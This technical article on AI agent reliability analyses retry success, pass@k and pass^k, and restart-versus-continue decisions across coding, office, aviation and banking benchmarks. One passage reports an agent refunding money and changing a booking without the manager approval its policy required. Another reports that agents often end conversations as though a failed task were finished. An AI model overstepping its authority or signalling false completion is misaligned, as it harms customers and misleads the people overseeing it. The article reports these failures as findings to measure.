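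The intraclass correlation $\rho$ takes only pass@1, written $s$ below, and pass^2. Since pass^2 is the average of $p^2$ over tasks, the definition of $\rho$ becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{pass}^2 - s^2}{s(1-s)}.$$

For the easy and hard checkpoints, pass^2 is 41%, so $\rho$ is $(0.41-0.25)/0.25 = 0.64$, as before. If a benchmark reports pass@2 instead, we can still calculate $\rho$, because pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to $2s$.

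This calculation needs the unbiased estimate of pass^2. The simpler method adds $(1-\rho)/n$ to $\rho$, so with five runs per task, independent attempts would appear to have a $\rho$ of 0.2.

### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, first published in August 2026, has enough runs per task to show what a long series of retries would achieve. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks from retail, hotel booking, car insurance and company support desks, running each task 20 times. In a typical task, the agent talks to a simulated user (another language model with a fixed goal and a list of facts), consults the company's policy and changes records in a database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one, and the attempt fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. The system resets the database before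 every attempt, so each retry starts afresh.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a pass@1 of 46.28% and a pass@20 of 84.81%. Up to 19 retries would therefore recover

$$\frac{84.81 - 46.28}{100 - 46.28} = 72\%$$

of its first failures, provided a perfect verifier picked out the successful attempt. If the attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, 19 retries would recover all but about one failure in 130,000. The difference comes from the 77 tasks that GPT-5.2 never solved. They make up 15% of the benchmark but account for 28% of first failures.

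GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks in all 20 runs, which is 8.7% of the benchmark, yet its published pass^20 is 11.75%. The unbiased estimator would give 8.7%, because with 20 runs and $k = 20$ it counts only tasks without a single failure. Li and colleagues use a simpler estimate, $(c/20)^{20}$, where $c$ is the number of successes. It gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 and one with 18 successes a score of 0.12. Together, the partial scores add the equivalent of 15.6 tasks. Li and colleagues chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ successes, so it hardly distinguishes between weak models.

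They don't seem to have applied it to every model. The published pass^20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches 241/507, the share of tasks it always solved. To keep the comparison fair, the table below gives this share for all models.

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 runs | Solved in all 20 runs | First failures that up to 19 retries would recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 38% |
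| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% | 72% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often on a first attempt, but GPT-6 Astra is more likely to fail again on a task it has already failed. Kimi-K3 fails at least once on most tasks and solves nearly all of them eventually. GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, always succeeding on 231 and always failing on 147. Whatever happened on the other 129 tasks, a single retry would succeed after at most 16% of GPT-6 Astra's first failures, so $\rho$ is at least 0.72.

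The ranking therefore depends on how many attempts an agent gets. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are the top two of 18 models by tasks solved every time, but ninth and eleventh by tasks solved at least once. Claude Opus 5 is the better choice for a company that lets an agent act once with nobody checking, and Kimi-K3 is better for one that can run 20 attempts and recognise a correct result.

These figures probably overstate what blind retries would achieve at a support desk. The simulated user's wording varies from run to run, whereas a real customer's message stays the same after a rollback. The simulated user also sometimes invents facts. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6% as contradicting the available information or making important unsupported claims. In conversations with GPT-5.2, they flagged 24%. Human reviewers confirmed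 only about half of the flags in a sample, but some of GPT-5.2's failures may still come from an invented detail that doesn't recur in the next run. API errors also count as failures, and many of those runs would pass on a retry with nothing changed.

One model may solve a task that another never does. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Pass@k rose more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. Across all available models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that rerunning all those models indefinitely would solve less than 70%. When pass@k levels off for one agent, there is therefore good reason to stop retrying with it and try a different model before abandoning the task.

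### Have agents become more consistent?

Agents have become much more accurate since 2024, but a Princeton project found little improvement in consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The project's website, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k "substantial across all models". Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

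Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a score that has a direct connection to retries. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task, that task scores

$$1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p),$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The product $p(1-p)$ is the chance that a first attempt fails and a retry succeeds. An agent with a score of 1 always gets the same result on the same task, so retrying is pointless. With only five runs, the estimate $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ averages four fifths of the true value, so it needs correcting. After that correction, an agent with 80% accuracy would succeed on 62.5% of retries after a first failure if its score were 0.6, but on only 31% if its score were 0.8.

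The consistency score is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score of 1, so its score can fall as it starts to succeed in some runs, even though it does no worse on any task. At the other end of the range, an agent that succeeds in 95% of runs can't score below 0.81. This may explain part of the weak trend and part of why small models score well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. They also note that some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they fail those tasks every time.

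The experiment has other limits. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where possible, which they note may make agents look more reliable than they would be at a higher temperature chosen for accuracy. The airline tasks are few because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly is marked as failing however many times it retries.

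In the ThinkingBox results, some newer models appear far more consistent than their predecessors, at least on office tasks. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, pass@1 rose by only 12 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs rose from 8.7% to 45.6%. The share never solved also nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%. As a result, retries would recover 30% of GPT-6 Astra's first failures, down from 72% for GPT-5.2. By contrast, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, the number of tasks never solved fell from 222 to 106, while the number always solved rose from 70 to 241. The share of first failures that retries would recover hardly changed, from 36% to 38%.

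### Consistency on easy questions

Even on questions that most people find easy, the best models do not succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model gets credit under "family pass^4" only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and across the variants.

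The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for occasional success, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

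The gap is probably smaller for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The family scores also can't be converted into the chance of a successful retry, because they mix repeated runs with changes to the question. A model that always solves three variants and always fails the fourth gets no credit for the family, but retrying the fourth would never succeed.

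Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. If a model can't make out the steam in a picture, thinking longer about the same picture may not help.

### What the two measures leave out

Both measures count successes and failures without recording why an attempt failed. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room and refunded money without that approval. Fifteen unrelated mistakes would have given the same pass@k but called for a different remedy. The remedy here was 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, after which the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and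 the number of benchmark tasks it solved every time rose from 38 to 107.

Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by type. On average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition in 80% of a model's failures. But this category is so broad that two failures at the same task could both belong to it and have different causes. The paper also reports the category by model and domain rather than by task.

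Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. This is possible in ThinkingBox because its designers wrote down the correct final database for every task. A real support desk has no such answer key, and an agent's own behaviour is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85%, the agent ended the conversation normally, as if it had finished. In 67%, it had also changed a record and received no error from its last tool call. A system that relied on these three signs would accept two thirds of the failures and retry only the rest. If it instead ran all 20 attempts and chose one at random, its success rate would be no better than pass@1.

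Benchmarks measure pass@k and pass^k from the start of the task, whereas a rollback often returns the agent to a point partway through. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent misreads an instruction at step 5 and always fails, and that in the other half it succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is 40%, and a fresh restart after a failure also succeeds 40% of the time. Retrying from a checkpoint at step 20 works much less often. Out of 100 runs, 60 fail, and 50 of those have the misreading in their saved context, so they will fail again. Retries of the other ten succeed 80% of the time, so only about 8 of the 60 retries work, or 13%. Pass@k would be the same if the agent misread the instruction at step 45, but then a retry from step 20 would succeed as often as a fresh restart and save 20 steps.

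## How correlated are repeated attempts in practice?

When a coding agent fails a software task, a fresh restart succeeds about 10% to 17% of the time. In the largest collections of coding runs, the intraclass correlation ρ between attempts at the same task is 0.7 to 0.8. On banking and aviation tasks, ρ is often much lower, and one model succeeded almost as often on a retry as on a first attempt.

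### 147,002 runs of coding agents

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs released publicly by Nebius and NVIDIA. In each run, an agent tried to fix an issue in a real software project, and the run counted as a success if the changed code passed the tests. The runs cover four settings, each combining one model with one of two open-source harnesses, OpenHands or SWE-agent.

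The researchers estimated ρ by analysis of variance, which compares how much outcomes vary between tasks with how much they vary between runs of the same task. Suppose every task has $n$ runs. Let $W$ be the average variance of the outcomes within a task (counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0), and let $B$ be $n$ times the variance of the tasks' success rates. The standard estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (n-1)W}.$$

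Even if all tasks were equally hard, their observed success rates would differ by chance. Subtracting $W$ removes this effect, which matters here because three of the four settings have only about two runs per task, while the largest has about eleven.

For each ρ, the table lists the chance that a retry succeeds after one failure, $s(1-\rho)$, where $s$ is the success rate of first attempts.

| Harness and model | Tasks | ρ | Success rate | Chance that a retry succeeds |
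|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 6,306 | 0.80 | at least 46% | 9–20% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 7,885 | 0.77 | 47% | 11% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 14,142 | 0.71 | 33% | 10% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14,716 | 0.82 | at least 41% | 8–19% |

The success rates for Qwen3.5 are averages over the 7,102 tasks that both harnesses attempted, so they don't cover exactly the same tasks as ρ. For the other two models, Srinivasan and colleagues give success rates only under a limit of 75,000 tokens per run. The rates would be higher without the limit, so the table gives a range for the chance that a retry succeeds. The top of the range is $1-\rho$, the highest that chance can be however good the agent is. GPT-6 Astra's attempts were similarly correlated on ThinkingBox's office tasks, where ρ was at least 0.72.

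In another experiment, they tested how well the outcomes of some attempts predict the outcomes of others. For tasks with at least four runs in the largest setting, they used the success rate in half of the runs to predict the other half. Given one successful run and one failed run, usually from different tasks, this prediction favoured the successful one 97% of the time. Predictions from the text of the issue alone did so only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Coding tasks therefore differ enormously in difficulty for a given agent, and a few attempts predict that difficulty far better than the task's description does.

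Tasks that are hard for a model with one harness tend to be hard with another. Srinivasan and colleagues ranked the 7,102 shared tasks by how often Qwen3.5 solved them with each harness. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means that both harnesses put the tasks in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The true agreement is probably stronger, because with only about two runs per task, most success rates are 0%, 50% or 100%, and such coarse measurements tend to weaken a correlation. The harness still affects overall performance. Qwen3.5's success rate was 14 percentage points higher with SWE-agent than with OpenHands.

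### Counting retries in 1,200 runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). They drew 150 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and ran an agent eight times on each. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 0.7, and 68% of its runs succeeded. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none.

One can estimate how a fresh restart would have gone after a failed run by picking another of the task's eight runs at random. If the agent solved a task twice, each failed run has seven others to pick from, two of which succeeded, so a retry succeeds with probability 2/7. Six tasks were solved exactly twice, leaving 36 failed runs, so retrying each once would produce about 10.3 successes on average.

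| Successes in 8 runs | Tasks | Failed runs | Chance that a retry succeeds | Expected successful retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 224 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 1/7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2/7 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 3/7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4/7 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 5/7 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 6/7 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 | 7/7 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 150 | 380 | 17% | 64.9 |

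A retry would therefore succeed after 17% of failures, whereas 68% of first attempts succeed. This gives a ρ of $1 - 0.171/0.683 = 0.75$, and the analysis of variance gives the same figure. If the retry also fails, a third attempt would have a 9% chance of success, by the same kind of counting.

The 28 tasks that the agent never solved account for 224 of the 380 failures, or 59%. Up to seven retries would recover the other 41%. Many of the easiest failures to recover come from the 16 tasks where the agent failed only once, which make up 4% of failures but a quarter of the successful retries.

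These differences between runs seem to come from the agent and not from unreliable tests. Shen and colleagues evaluated 46 of the agent's patches a second time and got the same verdict for each. Their appendix reports 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51 as pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8, but these figures are pass^k, since pass@k can never fall as $k$ grows. The true pass@8 is 122 tasks out of 150, or 81%.

A weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 34% of runs in the same experiment. It never solved 65 of the tasks, always solved 14, solved 44 between two and six times, and solved the remaining 27 either once or seven times. These counts imply that a retry has a 13% to 16% chance of success and that ρ is between about 0.5 and 0.6. The weaker agent's attempts are therefore less correlated than the stronger agent's, but its retries are no more likely to succeed, because it solves fewer tasks overall.

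### Retries from a checkpoint

All the runs above started from the beginning of the task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested recovery from points partway through. They took 12 partly completed workflows in which an agent had to rank items, choose a path or filter a list. They injected four kinds of fault into each workflow, such as an outdated message or a wrong intermediate result, which produced 48 checkpoints. Qwen3-8B tried three ways to recover from each checkpoint: retrying the operation, verifying the current result or handing the work to a replacement agent.

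The researchers ran each of the 144 combinations of checkpoint and recovery action twice, with different random seeds. In the first round, 53 failed, and only 4 of those succeeded in the second. In the second round, 55 failed, and 6 of those had succeeded in the first. Across these 108 failures, the other run of the same combination succeeded 10 times, or 9%, although 62.5% of all runs succeeded. The implied ρ is 0.85, higher than in any of the coding data.

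Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, so the model could have answered differently each time, and the high agreement between runs is not just a result of near-deterministic sampling. But they limited each answer to 128 tokens, which leaves less room for two runs to diverge than a long coding session does.

The state of the workflow mattered more than how the agent tried to recover. At 15 of the 48 checkpoints, all three recovery actions failed both times, and those checkpoints account for 90 of the 108 failures. The data come from only 12 workflows, so the figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the overall success rate runs from 37% to 86%.

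Xu and colleagues also tried three GPT-5.6 models on 12 checkpoints where an agent had failed a command-line task. They chose a recovery action based on one set of runs and measured its success on another. When they based the choice on a single run per action, the chosen action succeeded between 1.4% and 8.3% of the time, depending on the model. This is weak evidence about retries in general, because the model broke the recovery procedure's rules in 487 of the 864 runs, for instance by not responding in the required way, so most runs ended before anyone could check the work.

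The same experiment shows that agreement between runs can be a poor sign of quality. For the weakest of the three models, two sets of runs agreed on the best recovery action 85% of the time, but only because every action had failed in both sets, so all were tied for best.

### Where results vary more

Agents' results vary more from run to run in aircraft emergencies. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) had 12 models act as copilot in a simulated cockpit on 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight. The models had no handbook or checklist and relied on what they knew about aviation. To succeed, a model had to reach every goal without ever breaking a safety rule. The simulator always responds the same way to the same actions, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

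Each model attempted each task three times. In 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. For comparison, three runs of Shen and colleagues' stronger coding agent would give mixed results on 16% of tasks.

Treating a retry of a failed run as a random pick from the task's other two runs gives an estimate of how often retries succeed. If a task has one failure and two successes, the retry always succeeds. If it has two failures and one success, each failed run has an even chance. Each task with mixed results therefore contributes one successful retry on average, so the chance that a retry succeeds is the number of mixed tasks divided by the number of failed runs. For all 12 models together, this is 268/1,604, or 17%, compared with a success rate of 39% for first attempts.

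Models vary widely around that average. The best one, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs and solved 39 tasks all three times. Its other 42 successes must have come from between 21 and 34 tasks with mixed results. Dividing that range by its 60 failed runs gives a retry success rate of 35% to 57%. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in 59% of runs, but the same calculation gives 10% to 20% for Qwen and 21% to 42% for Gemini.

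Many of these failures look transient. In two thirds of failed runs, the model reached all the critical goals, such as getting the engine running, but missed one of the others. For most models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so the model was capable of them. But Yuan and colleagues also found systematic mistakes. Different models gave the same reasons for actions that make sense in general but contradict the handbook for that aircraft. A retry is unlikely to correct such a false belief.

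*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows an even wider range. Four recent models made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Half of the tasks begin with a single instruction. In the other half, the agent also talks to a simulated employee, who provides information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. An attempt counts as a full pass only if it meets every requirement. The chances of a successful retry, given below, are calculated from the published pass rates and pass^2.

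| Model and type of task | Full passes | Tasks passed never / sometimes / always | Chance that a retry succeeds | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, single instruction | 55.0% | 5 / 12 / 8 | 24% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single instruction | 42.0% | 8 / 11 / 6 | 16% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, single instruction | 38.5% | 6 / 19 / 0 | 23% | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.7, single instruction | 34.0% | 5 / 19 / 1 | 27% | 0.22 |
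| Claude Opus 5.5, with employee | 44.0% | 7 / 16 / 2 | 26% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with employee | 42.5% | 11 / 9 / 5 | 11% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with employee | 36.5% | 6 / 18 / 1 | 26% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7, with employee | 36.5% | 3 / 22 / 0 | 32% | 0.12 |

Of the 200 combinations of model and task, 51 never ended in a full pass, 23 always did, and 126 sometimes did. On the tasks with a simulated employee, Grok's attempts were close to independent, and it passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Sol passed only 14, even though it was more likely to pass on a single attempt. Each ρ is a rough estimate because each row covers only 25 tasks, but the gap between these two models is too large to dismiss.

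As in ThinkingBox, some of the variation may come from the simulated person's changing wording. That can't explain all of it, because Grok's ρ is also low on the tasks without an employee. The strict grading probably contributes too. A banking task has many requirements, and an agent that understands the task can still fail by missing any one of them. If it misses a different one each time, some attempts will pass by chance.

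### The same mistake again

A high ρ shows that failures recur, but not whether the agent makes the same mistake each time. Rupawalla looked at the transactions and found that in several tasks the mistake was identical down to the cent.

In one task, a bank customer is due credits for two returned shipments, minus processing fees. All four models deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them to the account again, in 27 of 32 attempts overall. In 23 of those attempts, the customer received the same wrong amount, $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09. In another task, the agent has to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, and all 15 failures produced the same three wrong payments. The payments are consistent with leaving a $275 claim out of the calculation.

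These failures are systematic, like the misread boxes in the supplies task. The agents had the right figures but drew the same wrong conclusion from them each time. The mistakes also vary between models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol divided the $40,000 correctly in all eight attempts.

### Shared difficulty without influence

The formula $s(1-\rho)$ assumes that attempts at the same task share its difficulty but do not influence one another. Bay and Yearick measured both possible sources of correlation and found that differences in success rates across problems alone produce a ρ of 0.41 to 0.61. For a small model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they estimated the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem at about 0.0007, which is practically zero.

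This is to be expected for mathematics problems, where each attempt is a piece of text and nothing else changes. Agents' attempts can also share a leftover file or an outage, but evidence on whether this matters in practice is limited. Shen and colleagues reran the agent from the start on five of their tasks and compared the results with the original eight runs. They found no significant difference on any of the five, though with so few runs they would have missed a small one.

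ρ depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty for the agent, so the same agent can have a high ρ on one set of tasks and a low one on another. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the agent succeeded in two to six of its eight runs on 21 of the 150 tasks. On those 21, half of all runs succeeded, and a retry after a failure would succeed 49% of the time, so ρ is only 0.03. Choosing tasks by their results exaggerates the drop, since it removes tasks whose results were extreme by luck. Still, the drop shows that most of the 0.75 comes from tasks on which this agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

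### What the ceiling of 1/ρ limits

Bay and Yearick also use ρ to calculate how much repeated runs contribute to measuring an agent's accuracy. They borrow a formula from survey research, where interviewing five people in one household reveals less about a country than interviewing five people from different households. With $n$ attempts per task, the effective number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

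which approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows. With a ρ of 0.75, eight attempts are worth 1.28 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1.33. For estimating the agent's average success rate on tasks of this kind, the 1,200 runs are therefore worth about as much as one run each on 192 different tasks. Someone who only wants to know the average should add tasks instead of repeating them. Repeated runs are needed to find out how often retries succeed.

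As Bay and Yearick stress, this ceiling concerns the precision of an estimate. It doesn't limit how many tasks an agent can solve by retrying. If eight attempts were worth no more than 1.33 independent ones for this purpose, the agent would solve at most $1 - 0.317^{1.33}$, or 78%, of tasks at least once. It solved 81%, and further attempts could only raise that figure. The ceiling doesn't apply to majority voting either, which has a different limit.

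### Faulty tasks

Some tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent. The tests may check for something that isn't in the instructions, or the answer key may be wrong, as in some of τ-bench's airline tasks. These tasks raise ρ and make retries look less useful than they are on sound tasks. A test that accepts wrong answers also raises ρ, because every attempt passes.

Shen and colleagues' data show how large the effect could be. Suppose all 28 tasks that their stronger agent never solved were faulty. Without them, 84% of runs succeed, retries succeed after 42% of failures instead of 17%, and ρ falls from 0.75 to 0.51. This assumption is extreme, since some of those tasks are probably just hard, and the agent might have solved a few with more attempts. Even so, repeated attempts at the remaining tasks would still be substantially correlated.

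Comparing several models helps to tell faulty tasks from hard ones. If one model fails a task eight times and another passes it, the task is sound. If every model fails, someone has to look at the runs. All 32 attempts at one of Rupawalla's tasks scored zero. In the run that Rupawalla traced, the agent made a genuine error. It read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn but left that amount out when calculating how much was still available.

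A step limit can make every retry fail, just as a faulty task can. Shen and colleagues stopped every run after 100 steps, and their weaker agent hit this limit in 48% of its runs. If a task takes that agent 120 steps, every attempt with the same limit will fail, but a higher limit might help.

A benchmark's ρ may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's work elsewhere, where the share of impossible tasks and the limits are different. Measuring it on one's own tasks takes two runs of each. The number of tasks with one success and one failure, divided by the total number of failed runs, estimates the chance that a retry succeeds. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed twice, 30 fail twice and 10 succeed once, there are 70 failed runs, and a retry will succeed about one time in seven.

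## How far back should the agent go, and is restarting better than continuing?

A retry can avoid a mistake only if it starts before the mistake, which often happens earlier than the step where something visibly goes wrong. But the further back the agent goes, the less of its budget may be left for the new attempt.

One run from Shen and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can make a mistake long before any symptoms appear. The agent was repairing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the code of the right class, but at step 6 it decided that a different class must handle the spacing. It first edited the code at step 23 and first saw an error at step 31. When the researchers let the agent continue from its state after step 5, it solved the task in 9 of 32 attempts. When it continued from its state after step 6, it failed all 32. Returning to a checkpoint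 saved just before the edit would have restored the original files but kept the agent's mistaken belief about which class to fix.

### Prefix value and restart value

Suppose a run has a budget of $B$ steps and has used $t$ of them. Its history so far, $h_t$, consists of the task and all the actions and results up to that point. Shen and colleagues define two probabilities:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success if the agent continues from } h_t \text{ with } B-t \text{ steps left}),$$

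$$R(b) = P(\text{a fresh run of the task succeeds within } b \text{ steps}).$$

$V(h_t)$ is the value of continuing from the prefix $h_t$, and $R(b)$ is the value of restarting with a budget of $b$ steps. If the $t$ steps already used count against the total budget $B$, restarting is better than continuing when $R(B-t) > V(h_t)$.

Suppose the budget is 100 steps, and six out of ten fresh runs succeed, after 35, 45, 50, 60, 75 and 90 steps. At step 40, an agent that has adopted a wrong diagnosis has a 20% chance of success if it continues. A fresh run would have 60 steps, and four of the ten runs succeed within that limit, so $R$ is 40% and the agent should restart. By step 60, the agent's chance of success if it continues has dropped to 15%, but a fresh run would have only 40 steps. Only one of the ten runs succeeds within that limit, so $R$ is 10% and the agent should continue.

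Going back to a checkpoint partway through can be better than either. If the agent in this example goes back to step 30, just before the wrong diagnosis, it keeps 30 steps of work and has 40 steps left, so it can complete any solution that takes up to 70 steps in total. If its first 30 steps were typical, that gives it a 40% chance of finishing.

If the number of steps didn't matter, the best checkpoint would be the one with the highest $V$. That checkpoint can come after the start if the agent has made real progress. In one run on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts from the start and in 10 of 16 from step 40. But such gains are uncommon in failed runs. Shen and colleagues found a clear rise in $V$ in only two of the 47 they measured. In most failed runs, the main reason to choose a later checkpoint is that it saves steps.

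### Measuring where a run goes wrong

To measure $V$, Shen and colleagues repeated each failed run's recorded commands one by one in a new container. After every step, they compared the output and the state of the files with the original record, and they discarded the run if anything differed beyond trivial details such as timestamps. About three quarters of runs passed this check.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. The agent continued from each checkpoint eight times, with its original context, a new random seed and the rest of its 100-step budget. Where the success rate dropped sharply between two checkpoints, the researchers tested the steps in between and increased the number of continuations to as many as 32. This took 15,576 continuations for the 47 failed runs of their main agent, or about 331 per failure.

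All 47 failures come from tasks with mixed results (two to six successes in the eight original runs). Such tasks account for only 84 of the agent's 380 failures, so the results below apply to fewer than a quarter of its failures. Most of the other failures came from tasks the agent never solved, where $V$ and $R$ are both close to zero from the first step and no choice of checkpoint would help a blind retry.

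Even on these tasks, most runs failed gradually rather than because of a single wrong step. In 17 of the 47, at least half of the total loss in $V$ happened at one step, as in the Matplotlib run. In the other 30, no single step accounted for that much of the loss. In one of them, the agent succeeded in six of eight attempts from step 5, but its chances fell over the next twenty steps as it pursued a mistaken idea about how SymPy simplifies fractions.

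The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step typically looked harmless, such as reading a file or searching for a name, but the agent's interpretation of what it had read had changed.

In every run, the researchers also found a point of no return, after which they could be confident that $V$ stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop. This point is easier to establish than the exact step where the run went wrong. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

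Part of the measured loss comes from the agent having fewer steps left at later checkpoints, not from its reasoning. Almost a third of the continuations ran out of steps. In ten of the runs, the researchers gave the agent the full 100 steps at every checkpoint, and the largest drop moved more than three steps later in four of those runs.

### Steps that model judges blame

Measuring $V$ this way takes far too much compute for everyday use. Asking a language model to read the failed run and name the first mistake takes less. Shen and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, then measured $V$ immediately before and after the steps the models named.

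At 66% of the steps the judges named, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. The drops measured at the other 34% are weak evidence that the judges were right, because the measurements are noisy, with 16 continuations on either side of each step. Even if $V$ had not changed at any of these steps, chance alone would have produced an apparent drop at up to half of them. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and 43 named a step after the point of no return. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

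This doesn't prove that the named steps were correct. $V$ is an average over what the agent might do next, so it already accounts for mistakes the agent usually makes. If the agent misreads an instruction every time it reaches step 12, its chance of success is as low before step 12 as after it. A judge that names step 12 has found a real mistake, but rolling back to step 11 won't help because the agent will repeat it. A drop in $V$ marks a decision that could easily have gone differently, which a blind retry can change.

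### What a restart gains

Shen and colleagues used the measured curves to calculate what would happen if the agent abandoned a run at various points and started afresh with its remaining steps. Their restart point is the first step where $R$ exceeds $V$ by at least 0.10. The last column of the table covers both successful and failed runs of the same tasks.

| Where the agent restarts | Failed runs restarted | Average step | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
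|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 47 | – | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 30 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Largest drop in $V$ | 47 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 47 | 43 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Step named by GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Step named by GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Step named by GPT-5.5 | 36 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Step named by OpenAI o3 | 34 | 44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
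| Always at step 10 | 47 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always at step 50 | 43 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Restarting at the measured point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge picks lowers it to between 0.36 and 0.41. However, the comparison favours the measured points, because it assumes that an agent using them never abandons a run that would have succeeded. Judges are assumed to interrupt successful runs as often as they found mistakes in the ten successful examples.

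On failed runs alone, restarting from the steps named by the two GPT-6 models works slightly better than restarting from the measured restart points, because the named steps come fairly early and nearly every run gets a second chance. These two judges do worse overall only because they also interrupt runs that were going well. GPT-5.5 and o3 share this problem, and they also either name late steps, which leave few steps for a new attempt, or find no mistake at all.

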